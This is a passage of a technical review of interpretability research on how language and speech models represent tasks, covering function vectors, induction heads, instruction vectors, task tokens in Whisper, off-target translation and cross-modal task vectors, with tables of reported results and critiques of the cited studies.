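$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

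In this example, the share for queries and keys is half of 20 plus half of 25, or 22.5 of the 30 points gained. The values account for the other 7.5. In the real experiments, on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the share for queries and keys was usually larger and more consistently positive. Contextualised values improved the vector in some cases and made it worse in others.

The last token's query vector could direct more attention to certain examples because of the examples themselves or because of the word the model has to transform. To find out which, the researchers replaced this vector with one computed from a prompt in which they had changed only the examples or only the word. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the examples shifted attention towards the ambiguous ones and damaged the function vector much more than changing the word, which mainly reduced the total attention to examples. The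 exception was capitalisation, where the word did more to direct attention. All these tasks are simple mappings, so the same pattern may not hold for tasks that take several steps.

### Induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation for in-context learning was the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues first described in 2021. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text contained "A B" earlier and reaches "A" again, the head attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to the token whose mark matches the current token.

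In the capitals prompt, an induction head has no earlier "Egypt" to copy from. At the last arrow, it would attend to "Paris" and "Tokyo", which followed the earlier arrows. Copying them would promote wrong answers, though both are capital cities. The outputs of function-vector heads, however, can lead the model to "Cairo", even in a prompt with no examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. For function vectors, they used the causal score of Todd and colleagues.

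The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads rank about as high on function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy, but some of the disabled heads scored highly on both measures. When they repeated the test but left the top 2% of the other kind of head intact, disabling induction heads in models above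 one billion parameters had about as little effect as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

The comparison is a little uneven because the function-vector score selects heads by their effect on answers, while the induction score selects them by where they attend. This difference would not explain why induction heads did no better than random ones. However, the spared heads may also perform induction, so the result applies only to heads that do little else.

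Earlier studies that credited induction heads with in-context learning often measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than how well it learns a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for this improvement in token prediction in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

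### How the two kinds of head arise in training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

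Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite way. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider an alternative, that these heads combine induction with another function, and their induction scores fall as that function takes up more of their attention. But heads with low induction scores also mattered a lot for accuracy, which counts against this alternative.

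The stepping-stone idea does not account for the function-vector heads that have low induction scores throughout training. Researchers could test the idea directly by suppressing induction heads early in training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Knowing the possible answers and picking the right one

To label film reviews, a model must identify "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers and choose the one that fits each review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, they looked for separate attention heads responsible for each.

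Both of their scores use the unembedding vectors of the labels. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that these vectors span, $a$ a head's output at the last token, $u_{y^*}$ the vector of the correct label and $u_{y'}$ that of a wrong one. Then

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*} \; a^\top (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

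A head that strongly promotes "positive" and "negative" by equal amounts has a high recognition score and a learning score of zero.

Yang, Cho and Inoue disabled the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B, using seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of outputs that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often gave the wrong one.

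The results were consistent when the researchers changed the examples. Disabling the learning heads made little difference when the letters of the example texts were scrambled, which left no mapping to learn. Disabling the original recognition heads also had little effect when the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", presumably because those heads were tied to the old labels.

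Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend mostly to the query. Recognition heads are also fairly consistent across datasets, but learning heads vary widely. A vector built from recognition heads restored accuracy on classification prompts that had no examples. A vector built from learning heads worked better for writing short reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of answers.

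"Task recognition" here means recognizing only what kind of answer a task requires. Labelling a review correctly and giving it the opposite label are different tasks, but they have the same two possible answers, so a high recognition score would not distinguish them. A model can also give the right kind of answer but fail to match each input to its correct answer. When Adler and colleagues injected a capitals vector into GPT-2 small, the model answered all 120 test queries with a capital city, but almost never the correct one.

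Induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and disabling them caused a similar collapse. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results, but Yang, Cho and Inoue also disabled heads that play both roles. The correct answer in their tasks is also always one of the possible labels, so copying from the prompt is probably more useful there than it is for naming a new capital.

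### Retrieving the answer from the prompt

When labels are arbitrary, a model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which class. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts in which "foo" might follow pleasant sentences and "bar" unpleasant ones. They tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with up to twelve examples.

About twenty middle-layer heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. At the last token, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens.

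To test this, they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept the original label. On prompts with six examples, the log-probability advantage of the correct label fell by 2.87. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed it by only 0.08.

So the mapping can stay spread across the examples, with the last token retrieving only the label it needs. The model may not need a compact vector for the whole task here. Retrieval could not produce "Cairo" from examples about France and Japan, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt. This difference may explain why attention to an example depends on how well it matches the query in Gao and Gao's experiments, but on how informative it is about the task in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. Gao and Gao's account covers only sentence classification, mostly with two classes.

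Retrieval can also depend on a more abstract match. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B patterns of arbitrary words, such as "dog cup dog, pen sky pen, tree lamp", where the next word should be "tree". No word recurs between examples, so a normal induction head helps little. Early heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, "symbolic induction heads" predict the next role, and later retrieval heads find the word in that role.

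Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracked these three groups in Gemma 2 2B as the number of examples grew. Accuracy on this pattern was 17% with one example and 99% with ten. Largely the same heads were responsible at every number of examples, but their individual effects grew by up to eight times. Copying their outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. At least on this task, further examples strengthen a mechanism that is already active with one example.

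Wessel also injected a function vector into prompts without examples, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads disabled, the same vector reached only 13%. So the vector can specify the rule, but the model still needs later heads to apply it. (Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, so the signal may have been far stronger than anything the model would produce itself.)

### Two rankings that choose different heads

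The mean-field method of Adler and colleagues does not always pick the same heads as causal selection. It ranks each head $h$ by the length of the difference

$$r_h = \bar z_h^{\text{task}} - \hat z_h$$

where $\bar z_h^{\text{task}}$ is the head's average output at the final colon of the task prompts, and $\hat z_h$ is the output predicted for a colon in ordinary text. A head can have a long $r_h$ without affecting the answer.

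In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods shared only two or three of their top ten heads. The heads from the causal method were in layers 12–15, and those from the mean-field method were mostly in layers 6–9. The next table gives accuracy on prompts without examples after injecting a vector built from each set of heads. "Outputs" means the sum of the heads' average outputs, and "differences" means the sum of their $r_h$.

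| Task | Causal heads, outputs | Causal heads, differences | Mean-field heads, outputs | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither ranking is better overall. The mean-field heads fail completely on capitals and currencies, while the causal heads do worse on translation. These results depend partly on how the vector is inserted. When Adler and colleagues added each head's contribution at its own layer, the mean-field heads reached about 20% on capitals, but the causal heads still reached about 90%.

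Adler and colleagues note that causal selection is noisier when the model can often guess the answer without useful examples, as with antonyms. That noise cannot explain the translation result, because the model rarely guesses translations correctly. The earlier heads may instead supply information that the later heads collect, in which case both sets would carry part of the task, but neither ranking tests this.

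The disagreement matters much less in GPT-J. For antonyms, capitals and past tense, the mean-field method selected four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published, and the two sets of heads performed equally well.

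## Task tokens, instructions and images as ways of setting the task

In most of the experiments so far, examples in the prompt set the task. A written instruction can set the same task, and some models have a special token for each task they can do. If a task had one internal code, all three methods would produce the same state, and a vector taken from one kind of prompt would work equally well in any other.

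### The token that sets Whisper's task

Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, can either transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English. It has two parts: an encoder turns the audio into vectors, and a decoder generates text while attending to them. As Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, explain, the decoder's input begins with a start token, a token for the spoken language and a token for "transcribe" or "translate". *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the two steps as

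$$h = E(A), \qquad p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

where $A$ is the audio, $E$ the encoder, $c$ the opening tokens and $p_i$ the probability of the next text token $y_i$.

The opening tokens $c$ do not appear in the first equation. For a given recording, $h$ is therefore identical whether the user wants French text or English text, and whatever distinguishes the two tasks must arise in the decoder. There, every later position can attend directly to the task token. Raina and Gales ran the 769-million-parameter version on French recordings. Changing the task token from "transcribe" to "translate" raised the average probability that the output was English, according to an automatic language detector, from 0% to 100%. (They also found that a short sound clip can override the token, an attack covered in a later section.)

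The equations don't show what the decoder does with the token. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Whisper that identified a speaker's accent with 97% accuracy and, in many decoder layers, separated speech from other sounds perfectly. But a recording has the same accent whether Whisper transcribes or translates it, so probes like these cannot show where Whisper represents the task.

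### How a language tag gets lost

Many multilingual translation models take a tag for the target language at the start of the source sentence. Unlike Whisper's task token, this tag goes through the encoder, so the decoder depends on the encoder's output to identify the target language. When the decoder fails to identify it, the model can translate into the wrong language, which is called an off-target translation.

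Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate between English and ten other languages. They tested it on the 90 translation directions among those ten languages; none of these directions appeared in training. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, and from Turkish to Gujarati the figure was 95%. Of the wrong-language outputs, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the input.

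Scarce training data explains only part of this. Translations between languages with plenty of data went off target 27% of the time, compared with 21% for translations from those languages into ones with little data. To find another cause, Chen and colleagues gave the encoder the same French sentences with different tags, averaged its output over each sentence and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Only the Turkish and Romanian tags produced compact, separate clusters. For the languages with more data, the points overlapped with one another and with those for English. The decoder had generated English far more often than any other language in training, so an unclear signal would tend to produce English output.

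A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the full space, but a second experiment supports the same explanation. When the researchers retrained the model so that no two languages shared an output token, the clusters separated and the off-target rate fell to 5%. This change also affects the decoder directly, so a clearer signal from the encoder may not explain the whole improvement. Separating the input vocabularies as well raised the off-target rate to 84%. Every non-English sentence in training had an English translation, so a model that recognized the input language could often ignore the tag.

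Separate output vocabularies also increased the model from 308 to 515 million parameters. A smaller version, which splits only the most frequent shared tokens, reduced the off-target rate to 8%.

*Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) proposes a different fix. A tag is only one token among many, so other source tokens can dilute its influence. The method inserts copies of the tag, called "registers", between the source sentence and the translation, one for each input token. The registers can attend to the source, but the translation can attend only to the registers and its own earlier tokens. All information from the source therefore reaches the translation through positions marked with the target language.

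The researchers trained models on sentence pairs that all included English and tested them on 41 languages. The table gives average off-target rates. "Decoder-only" models process the source and the translation in a single stack of layers.

| Model | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 48.40% | 26.69% |
| Encoder-decoder, some output tokens split by language | 42.98% | 21.73% |
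| Decoder-only | 22.21% | 19.01% |
| Decoder-only, registers without blocking | 32.11% | 34.22% |
| Decoder-only, registers with blocking | 4.65% | 3.65% |

The paper emphasises the drops from 48.40% to 4.65% and from 26.69% to 3.65%, but those comparisons also involve a change of architecture. The ordinary decoder-only models, at 22.21% and 19.01%, are fairer baselines. Registers without blocking made the problem worse, so extra copies of the task signal did not help while the model could bypass them. The vocabulary method from 2023 also helped much less here than in the original experiment.

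In ten translations, the registers' activations were, as expected, more similar to the source than to the translation through most of the network, then moved sharply towards the translation in the top layers. Larger translation models trained on many language pairs almost never translate into the wrong language, so this failure seems to depend heavily on training data centred on English.

General-purpose language models may represent the target language partly separately from the task of translating. *Translation Heads* (2026) studied 20 translation directions in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. It found that about 1% of attention heads played a considerable role in translation, and that the heads that identified the target language were distinct from those that preserved the meaning. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B use largely the same heads for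 translation across 56 directions, with Hebrew and Hindi differing most. The instruction "Translate into French" may therefore produce both a general translation signal and a signal for French. A model that lost only the French signal could still produce a good translation, but in the wrong language.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares examples with written instructions. It builds on the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, who shuffled the answers in the examples and scored each attention head by how well it restored the right answer. An instruction such as "Map country names to their capitals" has no answers to shuffle, so the comparison needs a different kind of uninformative prompt.

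Davidson and colleagues replaced each instruction with text of about the same length and about the same probability under the model. They used three kinds of control text:

- random-looking strings, sampled so that each token was about as probable as the matching token in the instruction;
- fragments of Wikipedia articles, such as "A major German defensive position";
- instructions for other tasks, such as "Create a plural from this".

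The last kind of control still indicates that there is a task, while the first two don't. Comparing them might separate heads that respond to a particular task from heads that respond to being given any task. But the researchers found similar heads with all three controls, so they averaged the scores.

They then scored each head by how much its average output from prompts with a real instruction raised the probability of the correct answer after a control text. The rest of the procedure, including the choice of layer for inserting the vector, followed Todd and colleagues.

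The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B examples of each task and asked it to write short and long instructions. For each model and task, they kept the five that worked best. They computed head averages from 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, and scored the heads on 25 control prompts. They used 50 datasets and selected 20 heads per model, mainly in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

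On prompts with neither instructions nor examples, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Written instructions gave about 83% in the instruction-tuned 3B model and 85% in the 8B one, so the vector captures much but not all of their effect. In the base 8B model, the vector worked poorly at the standard layer and best at a deeper one.

Each kind of vector also worked less well in the other's test setting. Instruction vectors had particular trouble when the prompt contained shuffled examples.

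### Overlap between the two sets of heads

Only 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples in both 3B models, and only 4 in both 8B models. The overlap is small, but two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The shared heads were mostly in later layers, where their outputs for examples and instructions were also more similar.

The cut-off at 20 matters more for instructions. Their effect is spread more evenly over more heads, so small changes in the scores could more easily change which heads are in the top 20. In these four models, the top 20 heads for examples had two to five times the average effect of the top 20 for instructions.

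To test whether the two sets of heads play different roles, Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their outputs. These worked less well than normal vectors. Accuracy was generally higher when they chose the heads with instructions and recorded the outputs on example prompts than when they did the reverse. As a control, they built vectors from low-scoring or unrelated heads, which gave no improvement over using no vector.

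They also scored each set of heads in both settings. The scores below are average gains in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, for the instruction-tuned models.

| Heads chosen with | Scored with | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | 2.56 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Examples | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Examples | Instructions | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.72 | 0.67 |

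Instruction heads have a larger effect when examples set the task than example heads have when instructions set it. The researchers conclude that learning from examples is more basic than following instructions, because the instruction mechanism uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main example heads contribute less to following instructions.

However, the scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because effects are generally larger in the example setting. In the 8B model, the instruction heads achieve 25% of the example heads' effect with examples, while the example heads achieve 28% of the instruction heads' effect with instructions. In the 3B model, the figures are 16% and 37%. On this relative measure the asymmetry reverses, and it also reverses in the two base models. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median effect over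 all heads is higher with instructions, but the median head has almost no effect in either setting, so the median is a poor guide to the top 20.

The mixed vectors are better evidence, but they have a similar problem. Outputs recorded on example prompts may carry a stronger task signal regardless of which heads they come from, which would favour the mix that did better.

Adding both complete vectors at once improved accuracy in every main model except base Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this gain comes from a stronger intervention rather than from new information, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked as well or better. But doubling matched the combination less often in the mismatched test settings and at the best layers, so the two vectors probably complement each other to some extent.

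### What post-training changes

Base models learn to predict text, and post-training then teaches them to follow instructions. Instruction vectors work much better in post-trained models. Davidson and colleagues traced this improvement in OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released the model at each stage of training. Accuracy with instruction vectors rose after supervised fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Vectors from examples in the prompt worked at every stage.

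Post-training mainly changed the instruction heads that examples did not share. These were several layers deeper than the example heads in base models and at about the same depth after post-training. The number of shared heads did not change, and their outputs did not become more alike. So post-training may develop a second way of setting the task rather than adapt the first. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on image captioning and found that instruction tuning can reduce reliance on examples, which hints that the two ways compete in these models.

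Some base models can still use an instruction vector taken from their post-trained version. In Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, such a vector brought the base model's accuracy close to what the same vector achieved in the post-trained model. In the Llama 3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. The results for the first three suggest that those base models can act on the vector but lack a good way of building it.

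In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite about OLMo 2, that base models can already represent the instruction but need post-training to use that representation properly. A linear probe on the last token of the instruction, before the query begins, identified the task with more than 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings per instruction, in both base and post-trained models. The two conclusions are compatible if post-training improves how the model carries the task from the end of the instruction to the last token of the prompt, where Davidson and colleagues extract their vector.

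Bigoulaeva and colleagues also copied the state at the end of the instruction into a prompt that contained only a filler token and the query. Copying the states from two layers at once helped more than the two separate effects would predict:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \geq f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the improvement in the correct answer's rank or logit, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the states from layers $i$ and $j$. They found the same pattern with logits as with rank. Rank alone could be misleading, because on their scale moving from tenth place to first counts for far more than moving from hundredth to tenth. If this pattern also holds for instruction heads, scoring them one at a time may have left some shared heads off the instruction list.

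### Using a task vector from text on an image

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) found much more sharing. They used the overwriting method of Hendel and colleagues on three vision-language models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one test, they saved the state at the final delimiter of a prompt with text examples such as "Greece: Athens". They then gave the model a picture of another country's flag and overwrote the state at the matching position with the saved one. If the model named the capital, the task had transferred from text to images.

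The table gives average accuracy on image queries for six tasks, including naming a country's capital, an animal's young and a food's colour. All the prompts and vectors use five examples. LLaVA-v1.5 cannot learn from image examples.

| Model | Text examples in prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
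| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Without any task information, accuracy was close to zero, and always giving the most common answer from the examples would have scored 14%. The averages don't show that LLaVA-v1.5 with the vector did no better than this strategy on animals' young and food flavours.

Patching in the text vector worked better than prompting with the text examples it came from. When text examples preceded an image, the models often described the image instead of continuing the pattern. They could evidently form a usable task representation from the text, but without the patch they often failed to apply it to the image.

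Text vectors also gave higher accuracy than image vectors on text queries, 65% against 42% in Idefics2. An image example is harder to learn from, because the model must recognize the flag before it can work out that the task concerns capitals. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect noisier image vectors rather than a different way of representing the task. Logit lens results support this interpretation. With both text and image examples, the top word was "headquarters" for the capitals task and "currency" for the currency task, but the image vectors produced more irrelevant words.

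Two of the vision-language models began as text-only language models, so Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only versions. These had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with the vision-language models' vectors, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. On image queries, they worked slightly better than the vision-language models' own text vectors. Training on images apparently left the way the models represent tasks largely unchanged.

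In Idefics2, vectors from written instructions worked about as well on images as vectors from five text examples. The average of the two performed 18% better than the example vector alone.

Luo and colleagues then gave Idefics2 an image and a prompt that set one task, and patched in an instruction for a conflicting task. For comparison, they put the new instruction in the system prompt, the text that normally sets a model's general behaviour. The table shows how often the model attempted the new task.

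| Kind of task | Original task only | New task in system prompt | New task patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the image | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Format of the answer | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Creative writing | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Question needing outside knowledge | 15% | 15% | 42% |

GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an answer as a success even if it was wrong or attempted both tasks. So the patch often redirected the model, but it didn't reliably replace the original task. For questions about the image, almost two thirds of the answers showed no attempt at the new task.

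### Shared states and separate routes

Luo and colleagues conclude that examples, instructions and images lead to a shared task representation, while Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions do not. Their methods explain much of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues use overwriting, which transfers the whole state at one position regardless of which attention heads produced it, while Davidson and colleagues use function vectors, which depend on the heads the researchers select. Both results would be correct if two kinds of prompt used different heads to build states that later layers use in the same way.

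In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B the same question about either an image or an equivalent text, such as how many bananas it contained. They then identified the attention heads and neurons that mattered in each case. On average, the two sets shared only 18% of their components. At the positions of the question itself, the overlap was 12%, even though the words were almost identical.

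Yet the components that processed the question were interchangeable. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the components for questions about text with those for questions about images, or vice versa, performance barely changed. The same was true of the components that generated the answer, but not of those that processed the text or image itself. Low overlap between sets of heads is therefore weak evidence that they do different things. In these experiments, text always set the task and only the data switched between text and images, so the results do not directly compare tasks set by examples with tasks set by instructions.

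Successful transfer is similarly weak evidence for a single code. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studied vectors for emotions rather than tasks. In Qwen3-VL, the vectors from text and from images had a cosine similarity of only about 0.24, but the text vectors steered the model's responses to images almost as well as the image vectors did. Vectors that point in quite different directions can evidently have similar effects, so the transfer from text to images in Luo and colleagues' experiments shows that the model can use either vector but does not show that the vectors are the same.

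The insertion method may also matter. Adding a function vector leaves in place whatever information the prompt put at that position, which can interfere with the vector's effect. This interference may partly explain why instruction vectors performed poorly in prompts with misleading examples.

Method probably doesn't explain everything, because both studies found that combining vectors from examples and instructions worked better than using either alone, which would be odd if the two were identical. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally, while the examples clarify the form of the answer. Averaging the vectors could also have reduced noise, and in the other study, doubling a vector accounts for some of the gain. Opiełka and colleagues also found near-orthogonal vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, which suggests that a vector can encode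 the format of a request along with its task.

The two studies used different models, and neither tried the other's method. A direct test would use one model, swap the internal states that examples and instructions produce by overwriting each with the other, and trace which attention heads produced each state. If the swaps worked equally well in both directions and the two sets of heads overlapped little, then largely different heads would be producing states that function the same way.

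## Readable task information and the state that drives behaviour

A probe can often identify the task from a state that has no effect when researchers patch it into another prompt. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probing and patching token by token.

### Readable at every token, transferable at one

They tested the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 simple tasks. These included antonyms, capitals, English-to-French translation and operations on short lists, such as picking out the colour in "blue, dolphin, swan". Every example in all 14 tasks had a "Q:" part and an "A:" part, and so contained the same five formatting tokens: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A" and the colon just before the answer. These tokens alone therefore do not identify the task.

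Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer and formatting token to tell the 14 tasks apart, then tested it on held-out activations. Once the prompt contained a complete example, the probes at all five tokens were right almost every time, whereas guessing would be right 7% of the time. Vocabulary could explain part of this accuracy, since only the capitals prompts are full of country names, but accuracy also stayed high on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or choosing its last word.

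For the patching test, the researchers saved the state at each formatting token and used it to overwrite the state at the same token in a prompt without examples. Only patching the state at the colon before the answer reliably made the model do the task. At the other four tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks, even though the researchers searched for the best layer for each token. The few exceptions, such as choosing the first of five words, probably arose because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input.

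The vector at the answer colon improves as examples accumulate. On 12 of the 14 tasks, its accuracy rose roughly in step with the accuracy of the full prompt, up to 32 examples. But the model does not carry this vector from token to token. It appears at an answer colon, is missing from the next formatting tokens, and reappears at the next answer colon. Qwen3 models showed much the same pattern with both function vectors and overwriting.

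### Counting, longer answers and mixed tasks

The two tasks that did not fit were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at both with more examples, but at all three model sizes, a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave.

Counting requires the model to track an intermediate result, and Li and colleagues suggest that this work may be spread over several tokens or layers. Another possibility is that overwriting the colon erases partial results that earlier layers stored there. Erasure is probably not the whole explanation, because function vectors leave the old state in place and still did not solve the problem in Qwen3.

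Other tests required several words of output. Patching in one vector once, at the answer colon, was sometimes enough for the whole answer, such as when the model had to repeat one task on three words. In other cases, accuracy fell from one output word to the next.

The fall was sharpest when each word needed a different task. For the input "upper, Greece, artists", the correct answer was "lower, Athens, artistes", which required an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The vector from the answer colon set only the first of these tasks.

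The vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between the outputs. Li and colleagues saved the state at a comma in a prompt with eight examples and patched it into the matching comma in a prompt with no examples. The next output was then correct 30–46% of the time in the Gemma models and 20–29% in the Qwen3 models. When they patched the state from the answer colon into the comma instead, the next output was correct less than 0.5% of the time. Any outputs after that were correct less than 2% of the time in both versions of the experiment.

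Even the better comma results are lower than those of a single-task vector, so the later tasks may depend on the colon and the comma together. Someone steering a model through a sequence of tasks would probably have to intervene again at each boundary.

### Whether the other readable states are inert

Li and colleagues call the task information at the other formatting tokens "inert". Their main patching test supports the narrower claim that this information cannot set the task from its usual position. When they moved the state from the colon after "Q" to the answer colon, it partly restored the task. So that state contains something usable, but the model makes little use of it in its original position.

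The information that probes can read also overlaps with the information that can be transferred. In Gemma 3 27B, probes trained only on the other formatting tokens could identify the task at the answer colon. They were always right for most tasks, and right 75–81% of the time for a group of list operations, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Li and colleagues also found the 20 directions along which the transferable vectors varied most. For the simpler tasks, 40–60% of what the probes read lay along these directions, compared with 10–25% for the list operations.

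Li and colleagues' patches test whether a state is sufficient to set the task, but they don't test whether the answer colon depends on that state when the examples are present. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) came closer to testing this by changing the states of the examples. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe identified eight tasks with 100% accuracy from the state of the last token of the last example. Replacing that state with the average state from another task never switched the task at any of the 28 layers. Replacing it with zeros or noise at layer 14 did not lower the model's accuracy.

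Replacing many states at once could switch the task. The researchers gave the model examples of repeating a word ("cat" to "cat cat"), then replaced the layer 8 states of all the example answers with states from capitalisation prompts. In 94% of trials, the model capitalised the word instead of repeating it. So the model can do without one readable copy of the task information because the others are enough, even if the copies matter as a group.

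That 94% comes from a favourable pair of tasks. The average over 56 pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer failed completely between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop, so the patch may have transferred the answer's format more than the task. The paper's title is also too strong, because Cheng and Zhang did not patch the token just before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues could override the examples with a single patch.

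A model can also fail to use information from its context after a short delay. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on random walks through a set of words, in which each word could be followed only by certain others. The models could continue a walk that had begun in their own reply, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few special tokens separated it from the reply. Longer walks did not solve the problem.

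### Steering when the logit lens cannot find the answer

Nadaf reports that steering works where the logit lens fails to find the answer to the query. This mismatch looks like the opposite of the one Li and colleagues found, but they used probes to look for the task rather than the answer.

Nadaf compared the lens with steering on 12 tasks in six models (a base and an instruction-tuned version each of Llama, Gemma and Mistral), for a total of 72 cases. The prompts named the task but had no examples. The lens counted as a success if, at its best layer, the first token of the answer ranked in the top ten for more than 10% of inputs. Steering counted as a success if adding the task's vector gave more than 10% accuracy.

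| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected most mismatches to be answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce. Only three were, all in Mistral, and they are weak evidence. One was spelling a word backwards in the base model, where the lens scored 14% and steering 8%, on either side of the 10% threshold. The other two were reversing the sentiment of a phrase, where Nadaf checked only whether the lens pointed to positive or negative, so guessing would easily pass the threshold.

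The ten cases in the other direction include some large gaps. For capitals in base Llama, steering reached 88%, but the lens found the answer for at most 5.6% of inputs. The lens was applied to runs without steering, though. At the last layer it gives the model's ranking of the next token, so a low score at every layer means that the unsteered model would rarely have given the answer as its next token. The vector may have started a computation that would not otherwise have happened, which would explain why the answer was missing without steering. The task itself may well have been readable, since the prompts named it, but Nadaf did not train a probe to identify it.

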